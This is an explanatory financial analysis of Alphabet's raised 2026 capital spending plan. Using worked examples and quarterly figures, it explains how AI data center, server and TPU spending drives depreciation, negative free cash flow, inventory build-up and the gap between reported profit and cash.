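# Free cash flow, depreciation and margins under Alphabet's $195–205 billion capital spending plan for 2026

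## The July 2026 plan and the accounting terms it requires

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, gets about two thirds of its revenue from advertising on Google Search, YouTube and other sites. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other organizations, is growing much faster. Both businesses run on data centers, most of which Alphabet builds for itself. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the cash a company spends on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets. Alphabet reports it as "purchases of property and equipment". The vast majority goes into what the company calls technical infrastructure: servers, network equipment and data centers, now mainly for AI.

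On its quarterly earnings call on July 22, 2026, Alphabet (2026) told analysts that it expected capex of $195–205 billion for the year, up from its previous forecast of $180–190 billion. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, attributed the increase primarily to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". The new plan would more than double the $91.4 billion Alphabet spent in 2025. The middle of the range, $200 billion, is about half of the company's 2025 revenue. Even the bottom of the range exceeds the $185.7 billion in cash that its operations generated in the twelve months to June. The quarterly report also showed that free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, was negative.

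### How the 2026 forecast grew

Companies call such a forecast guidance, and management can revise it. Alphabet raised its guidance twice. On February 4, it forecast spending of $175–185 billion, rising over the course of the year (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). On April 29, Ashkenazi raised the range to $180–190 billion to include investment associated with Intersect, a supplier of data center and energy infrastructure whose purchase Alphabet had completed in March (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). In July, Alphabet raised the range by another $15 billion, to $195–205 billion. It left the range unchanged in October, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

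The forecast rose by $20 billion between February and July, and Intersect accounts for a quarter of that. Some of the other $15 billion, which Alphabet added in July, could be money it would otherwise have spent in 2027, because "faster delivery" can bring payments forward. Capex records cash when it is paid. If servers planned for early 2027 arrive in November 2026, Alphabet may pay for them in 2026, which raises that year's capex even though the company has ordered nothing extra. Ashkenazi had warned in February that the availability of supply, the price of components and the timing of payments could all change reported capex. The company did not say how much of the July increase came from timing. Timing is less likely to explain all of it, because Ashkenazi also repeated that she expected 2027 capex to be significantly higher again.

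Computing capacity can become available well after Alphabet pays for it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told analysts in February that the capacity Alphabet could offer in 2026 depended on what it had done in prior years, and that the 2026 spending was largely for the future. He expected the company to remain short of capacity all year, and Ashkenazi still described it as supply-constrained in July. Alphabet therefore has good reason to accept and pay for early deliveries from suppliers and builders.

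The spending itself had surprised nobody. Analysts had expected $44.8 billion of capex for the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and the actual figure was $44.9 billion. The news lay in the forecast for the remaining months. Here are the five most recent quarters, which Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, took from the company's October presentation:

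| Quarter | Capex, $ billion | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 24.0 | +83% |
| Q4 2025 | 27.9 | +95% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.7 | +107% |
| Q2 2026 | 44.9 | +100% |
| Q3 2026 | 51.4 | +114% |

Alphabet's quarters follow the calendar, so the last row ends on September 30. Capital spending in the first three quarters of 2026 totals $132 billion. Rijo calculates that Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion between October and December to land inside its range. That is 23% to 42% more than in the third quarter, an increase of nearly $12 billion at the bottom of the range and almost $22 billion at the top. The largest increase from one quarter to the next in the table is about $9 billion.

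That is a lot to spend in one quarter, but Alphabet already had the first nine months' figures when it confirmed the forecast in late October. Spending looks more likely to fall in the lower half of the range than the upper. A small miss would mean little, because a large payment can easily slip from December into January.

### What Alphabet has said about 2027

Alphabet has not said how much it plans to spend on capex in 2027. In April, Ashkenazi said she expected it to "significantly increase" from 2026. When Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, remarked that she had not quantified this, she answered that there would be more clarity about the number on a future earnings call. In July she repeated the expectation and again put off the details. According to Gerut, she said in October that more would come in the fourth quarter, which presumably means the results that Alphabet will publish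 early in 2027.

A figure of $300 billion for 2027 has spread all the same. Directly after the company's confirmation of its 2026 forecast, Gerut writes that unnamed observers expect capex to rise to that level in 2027, so a reader could easily take the figure for guidance. It was already circulating on the day of the July report. *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调*, 李's preview for a Chinese financial news site, summarized the views of Robert Castellano, who runs the research firm The Information Network. Castellano thought the existing 2026 range too cautious and predicted $190–200 billion, slightly less than Alphabet announced that evening. He also believed the company had said that 2027 spending would approach $300 billion, and expected it to stand by that statement. But in April Ashkenazi had declined to give any figure for 2027, so Castellano, or someone he relied on, seems to have mistaken a market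 estimate for a company forecast.

The same article cites Deutsche Bank, which had just raised its estimate for 2027 from $250 billion to $325 billion and forecast $365–370 billion for 2028. It is unclear who first arrived at the $300 billion figure, but it is an analyst estimate that Alphabet has not endorsed.

An estimate of $300 billion for 2027 is plausible, however. If Alphabet spends the $63–73 billion its plan requires in the last quarter of 2026, it will be spending at a rate of $252–292 billion a year. Holding that pace through 2027 would produce a total 26% to 46% above the middle of the 2026 range, and $300 billion is only slightly above the top of what that pace would produce. Deutsche Bank's $325 billion assumes some continued growth. The weakness of both estimates is that they depend on fourth-quarter spending, which Alphabet has yet to report.

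Alphabet's cash flow doesn't set an obvious limit on its capital spending either. In February, Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked whether the company aimed for a particular level of operating income or free cash flow when deciding how much to invest. Ashkenazi did not name one. She said Alphabet estimates what each proposed investment could yield in the near and long term, sets a total for the company, and then divides that total among the businesses. She said the decision also takes into account cash generation and the health of the balance sheet, but she gave no threshold for either. In July, she said the company would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns.

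### One server in two sets of accounts

Suppose a company buys a server today for $60,000 and expects to use it for six years. The company pays the cash immediately, so its capex this year is $60,000. But because the server will help earn revenue in each of the six years, accountants spread its cost over all of them, which reduces profit by $10,000 a year. This yearly expense is depreciation, and the six years are the server's useful life, which the company has to estimate in advance.

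That timing difference explains most of the changes in Alphabet's accounts so far in 2026 and most of the changes to come over the next few years.

To see the other terms at work, let the server earn something. Say that customers pay $25,000 a year to use it and that electricity and upkeep cost $5,000 a year. (These amounts are invented, and the example leaves out taxes and interest.)

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
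|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $25,000 | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Electricity and upkeep | $5,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| **Operating cash flow** | $20,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Capex | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| **Free cash flow** | −$40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Depreciation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| **Operating income** | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| **Operating margin** | 40% | 40% | 40% |

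Operating cash flow is the cash that comes in from running the business, before capex. Here it is $25,000 minus $5,000, or $20,000. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. In 2025, Alphabet had operating cash flow of $164.7 billion and capex of $91.4 billion, which left free cash flow of $73.3 billion.

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, which include depreciation but not capex. Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet had operating income of $40.8 billion on revenue of $119.8 billion, a margin of 34%.

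In its first year, the imaginary server makes a healthy profit but runs a large cash deficit. Both figures are correct, and over six years operating income and free cash flow each total $60,000. Free cash flow shows how much money the owner needs to find and when. Operating income shows whether the server's revenue covers its cost, provided that the server stays in use for six years and customers keep paying.

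A company that buys a single server runs a cash deficit for only one year, but a growing company can run one for longer. Suppose it buys one server in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, each on the terms above. In the third year it pays $240,000 for new servers, while the seven it now owns bring in $140,000 of operating cash flow, so free cash flow is minus $100,000, compared with minus $60,000 the year before. Depreciation in the third year is only $70,000, and the operating margin is still 40%. Although every server pays for itself, the cash deficit grows for as long as purchases keep doubling. If the company bought nothing in the fourth year, free cash flow would rise to $140,000, while depreciation would stay at $70,000 and keep reducing profit until the servers reached the end of their useful lives.

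To an outside reader of such accounts, a bad investment looks much the same as a good one at this stage. If the company had bought seven servers that customers would abandon in year four, its first three years would show exactly the same numbers.

Alphabet's capex is growing faster than its depreciation. In 2025, depreciation was $21.1 billion, or 23% of capex. In the third quarter of 2026, by Rijo's figures, depreciation was $8.4 billion against capex of $51.4 billion, or 16%. Depreciation grew by 49% over the year, while capex grew by 114%.

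## How the spending is divided among servers, data centers and TPUs

Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and data centers. Servers can go into service soon after they arrive, but newer machines outperform them within a few years. Data centers take longer to build and can house several generations of servers. The split between the two affects how soon a year's capital spending provides usable computing capacity and for how many years the resulting depreciation will reduce profit.

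Alphabet gives only a rough division. In July, Ashkenazi told analysts that about 60% of the second quarter's investment in technical infrastructure went into servers, which contain the chips, memory and storage. The other 40% went into data centers, including their power and cooling systems, and the networking equipment that connects the machines. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described a network that lets customers join a million AI chips at several sites into one supercomputer.

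### The 60/40 split in dollars

Ashkenazi did not say exactly how much of the second quarter's $44.9 billion of capex went to technical infrastructure, so the dollar amounts are upper limits of about $27 billion for servers and $18 billion for data centers and networking. If technical infrastructure made up 90% of capex, the figures would be roughly $24 billion and $16 billion. Rounding matters less, because each figure moves by less than $1 billion if "about 60%" means anything from 58% to 62%.

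The proportions have barely changed while the total has almost doubled. In April, Alphabet gave the same split for the first quarter, which works out at no more than $21 billion for servers and $14 billion for data centers and networking. Servers also took about 60% in the third quarter of 2025, according to a reposted news story, Infinity Compliance's *Google Cloud, Gemini power Alphabet earnings as ‘AI now driving real business’*. Capex was $24.0 billion that quarter, so at most $14 billion went to servers and $10 billion to data centers and networking. At the same proportions, the $51.4 billion of the third quarter of 2026 would include nearly $31 billion for servers and more than $20 billion for data centers and networking.

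Alphabet has expanded its buildings and networks about as fast as its servers, rather than mainly adding machines to buildings it already had, so more server purchases will probably follow. Suppose a company pays for a building one year before it pays for the servers inside, and both budgets double every year. If it spends $40 on buildings and $60 on servers this year, it will spend $120 next year on servers for those buildings. The finished sites will have cost $160, three quarters of it for servers, even though servers make up only 60% of the company's spending each year.

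The one-year gap is hypothetical, and some networking equipment arrives with the servers, so the real effect is likely to be smaller. But Alphabet is spending up to $18 billion a quarter on buildings and networks, and it presumably intends to fill the data centers with servers, since they earn nothing empty. This fits Ashkenazi's expectation that capex will rise significantly in 2027.

The split describes money already spent and is not guidance for the year. Applied to the middle of the 2026 range, it would give up to $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for everything else, but Ashkenazi did not divide the new range when she announced it. The split could change in the second half, depending on whether the faster delivery behind the July increase came from servers, buildings or both. The server share would rise above 60% if servers arrived early and fall if buildings were finished early.

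### Where a TPU appears in the accounts

Alphabet publishes no figure for its spending on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The TPUs it keeps are counted in the 60% that goes to servers. Alphabet describes its technical infrastructure as including both TPUs and Nvidia chips, so the server share covers machines with either kind, plus ordinary processors, memory and storage. Outsiders can't work out the TPU portion from the published split.

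In July, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the Cloud backlog was TPU sales, and Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked about the margin on those sales. Ashkenazi said the vast majority of the backlog was ordinary cloud contracts and that Alphabet does not break out margins for individual products or infrastructure components.

Even a published total for TPUs would not fit neatly inside capex, because the accounting depends on who ends up owning the chip.

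| Who owns the TPU | What Alphabet records first | What Alphabet records later | In Alphabet's capex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Property and equipment | Depreciation over the useful life | Yes |
| A customer | Inventory, until delivery | Revenue and cost of revenue | No |
| A partner company | Inventory, if Google sells it the TPU | Revenue and cost of revenue on that sale | No |

If a TPU system costs Google $60,000 to have made and Google installs it in its own data center, that cost is capex and is then depreciated, as with the server in the earlier example. If Google instead sells the system to a customer for $80,000 (both figures are invented), the $60,000 first counts as inventory, meaning goods held for sale. On delivery, Google records $80,000 of revenue and $60,000 of cost of revenue, so the whole $20,000 profit appears at once, with no capex or depreciation at any point.

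Google spends cash on TPUs whether it sells them or uses them itself. Equipment for its own use counts as capex, while TPUs made for sale are inventory, and building up inventory reduces operating cash flow. The $195–205 billion plan therefore excludes TPUs made for sale.

Alphabet's inventory gives some idea of how much Google has spent on TPUs for customers. It rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion at the end of June, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and to $13.3 billion at the end of September, by Rijo's figures. Some of that is phones and other devices, but Ashkenazi confirmed in July that the company builds inventory ahead of TPU deliveries, and no other new product obviously explains a rise of almost $11 billion in nine months. The rise equals about 8% of the $132 billion of capex in the same period. It understates the spending on customers' TPUs because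 delivered systems have left inventory, but equipment for Google's own use still appears to be far the larger expense.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in October that all the TPU inventory corresponds to contracts that customers have already signed, according to a Chinese account of Alphabet's Q3 call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That makes unsold stock less likely, though a customer can still delay delivery or run short of money.

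In the third case, a partner owns the machines. In July, Pichai cited a project with the investment firm Blackstone as one way to place TPUs in data centers other than Google's. If the partner buys the TPUs, the purchase is the partner's capex, and Alphabet records a sale. If Alphabet also invests in the partner, it records that investment separately.

This works only while the partner remains a separate company for accounting purposes. If Alphabet controls the partner under the accounting rules, it has to include the partner in its own accounts, and the partner's servers become Alphabet's property and equipment after all. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example of a partner that seems to remain separate: Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake and with which it has a $16.8 billion contract. Alphabet counts that contract in its revenue backlog,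 which it could hardly do if Crux belonged to the group, because group accounts cancel out sales between members.

### When TPU sales become revenue

Alphabet generally recognizes revenue from a TPU system when it delivers the system, which can be long after it signs the contract. In April, Alphabet announced that it would begin delivering TPUs to a small group of customers for their own data centers. Ashkenazi expected a small percentage of the revenue later in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027.

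The first TPU sales came in the quarter that ended in June. In July, Ashkenazi described them as a small amount of the total and still expected revenue from them to rise toward the end of 2026. Alphabet called third-quarter sales "a meaningful contributor to revenue growth", Rijo reports, but they remain a minor part of Google Cloud's $30.7 billion of quarterly revenue. According to 网易, management attributed the vast majority of that to Google Cloud Platform, its computing and AI services for businesses, and said growth would have been very strong without TPU systems. Management still expects the large increase in TPU revenue to come in 2027.

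The timetable covers only the agreements that Google had signed when Ashkenazi spoke, and new ones could bring in revenue later. Ashkenazi warned in April that this revenue would fluctuate with shipping dates, so individual quarters will be hard to interpret.

Google Cloud records revenue from a three-year TPU rental over all three years, but it records nearly all the revenue from a TPU sale at delivery. If TPU sales make its revenue jump in 2027, it will have to deliver as many systems again in 2028 to keep revenue from those sales from falling.

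### What Google uses the computing for

Because computing capacity is short, Pichai has to choose which uses come first. In July he said that Google's first priority is what it needs to develop frontier AI models, meaning models as capable as the best in the world. The main consumer products, such as Search and YouTube, come next, together with Google Cloud.

Within Google Cloud, Pichai gives priority to running Google's Gemini models for business customers and to services such as data analysis and cybersecurity. Customers who want only computing power to run their own software have lower priority. For them, Google is increasingly looking to put TPUs in the customers' own data centers or in those of partners.

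A TPU installed in one of this last group's own buildings uses a chip that Google could have kept, but none of Google's floor space or electricity. Selling TPUs therefore helps Google most if it is shorter of finished data centers than of chips, so the sales may be a sign that it is. Pichai didn't say so, and Google may have other reasons to sell. In April he said that financial trading firms wanted TPUs on their own premises and that direct sales help Google achieve economies of scale.

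Gemini 4 is an example of the priority on frontier models. Google was training it over the summer in what Pichai called "our most ambitious pre-training run yet". Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from large amounts of text and other data. It uses a great many chips and brings in no revenue until the model is ready. In October, Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, and two weeks later announced a stronger one, Carbon, initially for selected cybersecurity defenders. According to 网易, Pichai said that developers' use of Argon had grown 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had, despite the shortage of computing capacity.

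Once a model is finished, the work shifts to serving, which means running the model to answer users. Unlike training, serving requires more computing with every additional customer.

*Google Earning Report*, a post on the personal blog Lokenauth, reports Ashkenazi as saying that just over half of Google's machine-learning computing in 2026 would go to Cloud customers and the rest to internal uses, such as research, Search and advertising. This is compatible with Pichai's order of priority, because Google can meet its researchers' needs first and still have more than half left for Cloud.

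That share doesn't apply to the $195–205 billion, though, because it describes computing that Google uses in 2026, and the 2026 capex is largely for later years. Google can still change how it will divide the computing that comes from this year's spending. In April, Pichai said Cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand, so Google is already losing some sales because of its order of priority.

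### What TPUs do to the cost of computing

Alphabet introduced its eighth generation of TPUs in April, the first with separate chips for training and serving. TPU 8t, the training chip, has three times the processing power of Ironwood, the previous generation. TPU 8i, the serving chip, delivers 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor, according to the company. Google also buys Nvidia chips, including the new Vera Rubin systems, and uses both Nvidia chips and TPUs for most of its cloud customers.

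If the claim about TPU 8i is accurate, work that cost $100 on the older chip now costs about $56. That would be a big saving for Google on services as large as Search. But the comparison is with an older TPU, so it doesn't show that TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's current chips. The figure for TPU 8t is even less useful, because a chip with three times the processing power could also cost three times as much.

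Google's experience in Search is a better guide to costs in practice. By April, the cost of the main AI responses in its two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, had fallen by more than 30% since Google moved them to Gemini 3. Pichai said in July that AI Mode responses were cheaper than at any time since launch. He credited both hardware and engineering. Better software can produce such savings on any chip, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the drop is due to TPUs. When Nathanson asked about margins, Ashkenazi said only that there are benefits to designing and manufacturing one's own chips.

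TPUs probably save Google money. Google uses so much computing that it can spread the cost of designing a chip over a huge number of units, and it avoids paying another designer's profit margin on each one. There is no published figure for the saving.

Cheaper computing has not reduced the total bill. If the cost of each response falls by 30%, a 43% rise in usage cancels the saving. Customers who connect their own software to Google's models processed almost 32 billion tokens (small units of data, often parts of words) a minute in October, up from a little over 16 billion in April. Those customers are not the users of Search, so the 30% saving and the growth in tokens describe different workloads, but usage growing that fast would more than offset a saving of that size.

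### Computing from other companies

Google also pays to use other companies' data centers while it builds its own. Ashkenazi calls this third-party capacity a bridging strategy. In July she said Google would expand it in the third quarter, which would reduce Cloud margins somewhat. A further expansion is due in the fourth quarter, according to 网易.

One supplier is SpaceX, which also runs AI data centers. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler mentioned the deal in July when he asked how Google could release models faster. Pichai talked about the models but did not give the contract's price, size or length. When Shmulik asked about third-party deals in general, Pichai said that the arrangement was for some very large Cloud customers, and that the cost might be very high for a few months but would pay off over the life of the customer's contract. He gave a six-month deal as an example. He spoke of a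 single "bridge deal", so he may have meant the one with SpaceX, but that is not enough to conclude that the SpaceX contract lasts six months.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a customer offers Google $10 million a month for three years. Google won't have capacity of its own for six months, and renting it elsewhere would cost $14 million a month. Once its own data center is ready, the work will cost $6 million a month. If Google rents until then, it loses $24 million in the first six months and makes $120 million over the remaining thirty. It ends up $96 million ahead, compared with nothing if the customer had gone to a competitor.

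The deal breaks even after twelve months, so it loses money if the customer leaves sooner. Each month that Google's new data center is late also replaces a $4 million profit with a $4 million loss. Pichai's reasoning is sound for customers with long contracts, provided the bridge is short. Expansion in two consecutive quarters means that Google's own construction has not yet caught up, but it doesn't prove that the bridge is becoming permanent, because Google may simply be serving more customers this way.

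Third-party computing capacity may never appear in capex, because Google does not buy the machines. If the supplier runs them and Google pays for computing as a service, the payments are operating expenses. They count as cost of revenue when the computing serves customers and as research and development when it trains models. If the contract gives Google control of particular machines for a set period, it may count as a lease. Google would then usually record an asset and a liability for any lease longer than a year, but not a purchase of property and equipment.

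Under a service contract, Google pays as it uses the computing and the full cost reduces profit immediately, whereas it pays for a server upfront and spreads the expense over several years. The contract payments still reduce free cash flow, because they lower operating cash flow. If Google rented more and built less, its capex could therefore come in below the forecast even as its total spending on computing rose.

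## Why free cash flow turned negative

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 because capex had doubled in a year while operating cash flow had grown much more slowly. In the third quarter, capex rose again, operating cash flow was lower than a year earlier, and the deficit widened.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion |
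|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | +24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | +24.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | +10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

The two negative figures appear in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The cash flows for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting figures for shorter periods from those for longer ones in Alphabet's accounts. Some rows are off by $0.1 billion because of rounding.

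The second quarter was probably Alphabet's first with negative free cash flow since Google went public in 2004. Free cash flow had been comfortably positive for years, but the company's quarterly reports compare each quarter only with the year before, so they don't confirm that this was the first.

Alphabet's free cash flow fell from $53.3 billion in the twelve months to June 2026 to $19.7 billion in the twelve months to September. The later period includes the third quarter of 2026, when free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, in place of the third quarter of 2025, when it was $24.5 billion. The twelve-month total is still positive only because it includes the last quarter of 2025, as free cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 was minus $4.8 billion.

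Alphabet's businesses still generate cash. Operating cash flow covered 87% of capex in the second quarter and 82% in the third, and the rest had to come from savings, debt or share sales. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, exaggerated when he wrote that Alphabet was now paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash".

### What changed between the two third quarters

Free cash flow was $33.5 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Higher capex accounts for $27.4 billion of that, or 82%. The other $6.1 billion came from operating cash flow, which fell 13% even though operating income rose 30%.

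A company with rising operating income normally brings in more cash, so the $6.1 billion needs an explanation. Accountants calculate operating cash flow by starting with net income and reversing items that changed profit without moving cash, such as depreciation. They then adjust for changes in working capital, which is the money tied up in day-to-day business: goods in stock, bills customers have yet to pay and payments the company has made in advance, minus the bills it has yet to pay. An increase in working capital uses cash.

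Here is that calculation for both quarters, using figures from Rijo. The row for deferred taxes and other items is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 | −8.5 |
| Reversal of gains and losses on securities | −10.9 | +9.0 | +19.9 |
| Depreciation | +5.6 | +8.4 | +2.8 |
| Stock pay | +6.4 | +8.6 | +2.3 |
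| Deferred taxes and other non-cash items | +8.5 | +7.2 | −1.3 |
| Working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 | −21.2 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **48.4** | **42.3** | **−6.1** |

Before changes in working capital, cash flow grew by about $15 billion, or 34%, slightly faster than operating income. Working capital more than offset that growth, going from adding $3.8 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2025 to using $17.4 billion a year later.

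Part of the $17.4 billion is a fine that the European Commission imposed on Google in 2018 over its agreements with makers of Android phones. Google lost its last appeal in July 2026 and paid $5.2 billion, including interest, that month, according to Alphabet's second-quarter filing. The company had already charged the fine against profit in earlier periods, so the payment reduced third-quarter cash flow but not third-quarter profit.

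Without that payment, operating cash flow would have been $47.5 billion, only $0.9 billion less than a year earlier, so the fine accounts for nearly all of the fall. Free cash flow would still have been negative, at minus $3.9 billion.

In the third quarter of 2025, by contrast, Alphabet (2025) recorded a $3.5 billion charge for another European fine, this one over advertising technology, and gave bank guarantees instead of paying while it appealed. The fine therefore reduced profit but not cash. A $1.0 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026, for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, may have the same effect, since Google appealed both in October, as Rijo reports.

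Such payments are probably not one-offs. At the end of June, Alphabet had set aside $17.4 billion for fines and settlements, most of it for European fines. Subtracting the Android payment leaves about $12 billion that Alphabet could still have to pay in cash, depending on the appeals, without reducing profit any further.

Several other items used cash in the third quarter:

- "Other assets" took $7.8 billion, the largest amount.
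- Customers' unpaid bills grew by $3.9 billion, as one would expect when Cloud revenue doubles.
- Income taxes took $3.7 billion, meaning that Alphabet paid more tax than it recorded as currently due for the quarter. The same line had added $8.3 billion in the first half, so some of this was probably a delayed payment.
- Inventory took $3.2 billion.

Alphabet does not break down the money that went into other assets, which came to $10.0 billion in the first half of the year. The balance sheet gives a clue to where it went. Over the same period, other non-current assets, which Alphabet does not expect to turn into cash or use up within a year, rose by $24.7 billion. SpaceX shares account for $14.1 billion of the rise, which leaves over $10 billion. This could be advance payments to chip and memory suppliers under long-term contracts, since Alphabet has signed many of them, but this is a guess.

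Operating cash flow was also unusually high in the third quarter of 2025. It had averaged $32 billion a quarter in the first half of that year, then jumped to $48.4 billion, helped by working capital and a new tax law. The first nine months of 2026, when operating cash flow rose 13% to $127.1 billion, are a better guide to the trend than the third quarter, when it fell 13%. Even the nine-month growth was far slower than the growth in capex.

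### The cash tied up in inventory

Alphabet's inventory, probably mostly TPU systems for sale, rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, using $11.0 billion of cash. Increases in inventory used $0.6 billion in the first half of 2025.

If inventory had stayed level, free cash flow for the nine months would have been about $6 billion instead of negative $4.8 billion. This assumes Alphabet had paid its suppliers for all of the added inventory by the end of September.

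This cash should come back sooner than the money Google spends on its own servers, because Google recovers the whole cost of a TPU system once the customer has paid for it. Some customers may be paying ahead of delivery. Deferred revenue, which is money received for goods and services not yet provided, added $2.6 billion to cash in the third quarter, compared with $0.8 billion in the first half. But cloud and consumer subscriptions also produce deferred revenue, and Alphabet does not say how much came from TPU buyers.

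Alphabet's inventory is unlikely to shrink soon, because the company has to keep building systems ahead of the large deliveries due in 2027. A growing hardware business builds more machines than it sells, so inventory will probably keep reducing free cash flow for several quarters, even if every customer pays on time.

### A $112 billion profit beside a cash deficit

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, while its net income was $112.2 billion. Operating income was $40.8 billion. Nearly all of the difference between net income and operating income came from shares that Alphabet owns in other companies.

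Accounting rules generally require a company to report changes in the value of such shares as gains or losses, even if it sells none of them. The holder revalues a private company's shares when somebody else trades similar shares at a new price, or when it judges that they have lost value. Alphabet's gains on shareholdings came to $99.0 billion in the quarter, of which only $0.3 billion came from shares it had sold. According to the filing, the gains came mainly from SpaceX and "a private company". 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) names Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alongside SpaceX.

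Alphabet could not have spent these gains on servers. At the end of June, its SpaceX shares were worth $94.1 billion, and all were restricted from sale, some into the third quarter of 2027. Taxes on the gains are also postponed. At the 21% federal rate, those taxes would be about $21 billion, so the gains added roughly $78 billion to net income, which would otherwise have been about $34 billion.

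In the first half, Alphabet had net income of $174.8 billion but operating cash flow of $84.9 billion, of which it spent $80.6 billion on capex. Operating cash flow is calculated from net income by subtracting $135.8 billion of gains on securities, adding back $27.5 billion of taxes that Alphabet did not yet have to pay, and adjusting for depreciation, stock pay, working capital and a few smaller items.

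In the third quarter, by contrast, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, after a $10.7 billion gain a year earlier. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes most of the 24% drop in net income to that swing. The loss reduced earnings by 55 cents a share, according to Gerut. It did not contribute to the negative free cash flow, because no cash left the company.

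The shares are still valuable, and Alphabet can sell them once the restrictions end. But the proceeds would count as cash from investing, which is also outside free cash flow. The shareholdings are therefore irrelevant to whether Google's businesses can pay for their own data centers.

### What free cash flow leaves out

Free cash flow has gaps of its own, and at Alphabet most of them make the figure look better.

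Alphabet pays employees partly in stock. The cost reduces profit, but accountants add it back when they calculate cash flow because no money changes hands. In the third quarter they added back $8.6 billion. If Alphabet had paid the same amount in cash, free cash flow would have been close to minus $18 billion, before any effect on taxes. Existing shareholders bear the cost instead through dilution, as each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. Alphabet used to offset this by buying back stock. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026.

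Stock pay does use some cash, because when an employee receives shares, Alphabet typically keeps some of them and pays the employee's tax bill in cash. Payments connected with stock awards came to $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the free cash flow of $4.3 billion. Alphabet classes these payments as financing, so free cash flow does not include them.

Leases have had a smaller effect so far. Rent on an ordinary operating lease already reduces operating cash flow. Accountants treat a finance lease much like buying on credit, so most of the payment counts as repaying debt, and the company gets the use of a data center without recording capex. These repayments came to only $0.8 billion in the first half, but they could become much larger because Alphabet has signed many data center leases that haven't started yet.

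One unusual lease does reduce free cash flow. In June, Alphabet committed about $5.8 billion to a short-term lease starting in the third quarter. Accounting rules limit short-term leases to twelve months, so Alphabet will probably pay the full amount within about a year. Even payments over twelve months would reduce operating cash flow by nearly $1.5 billion a quarter.

Free cash flow also excludes money spent on buying other companies or stakes in them. Alphabet bought the cybersecurity company Wiz for $29.5 billion in March, and Intersect for $5.9 billion. Intersect owned $5.1 billion of property and equipment. If Alphabet had built those assets or bought them directly, it would have recorded the cost as capex.

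The calculation below adds these payments one by one for the first half of 2026, using the amounts in Alphabet's cash flow statement and lease note.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow as reported | +4.3 |
| Payments connected with stock awards | −12.1 |
| Repayments on finance leases | −0.8 |
| **Free cash flow after these two items** | **−8.6** |
| Acquisitions, including intangible assets | −33.7 |
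| Stakes in private companies, net of sales | −20.4 |
| **Total after acquisitions and stakes** | **−62.7** |

The first subtotal is a reasonable measure of what the businesses had left over, since Alphabet has to keep paying its staff. The second better shows how much money the company needed to find, but it overstates the continuing shortfall because Alphabet does not make a purchase as large as Wiz every half-year.

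At the end of June, Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment that it had already recorded as assets but not yet counted in capex, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. If it had kept these unpaid bills at $10.6 billion, free cash flow over the twelve months to June would have been about $35 billion instead of $53.3 billion. Part of the high capex since then presumably went to paying them.

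### Tax write-offs that bring cash forward

A US tax law enacted on July 4, 2025 lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately and write off eligible equipment faster. Its main equipment provision lets a company deduct the full price in the year the equipment goes into service.

Take the $60,000 server from the earlier example, and suppose that its owner pays tax at the federal rate of 21%. If the owner spreads the deduction over six years, it saves $2,100 in tax each year. If it deducts the whole price at once, it saves $12,600 in the first year and nothing afterward. The total is the same, but free cash flow is $10,500 higher in the first year and $2,100 lower in each of the next five. (Actual tax schedules do not follow the six-year life used in the accounts.)

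The faster deduction barely changes reported profit, because Alphabet still records the postponed tax as an expense. It helps cash flow most while purchases are growing, when the tax postponed on new servers exceeds the tax coming due on old ones. If Alphabet later cut its capex, free cash flow would recover, but higher tax payments would offset part of the gain.

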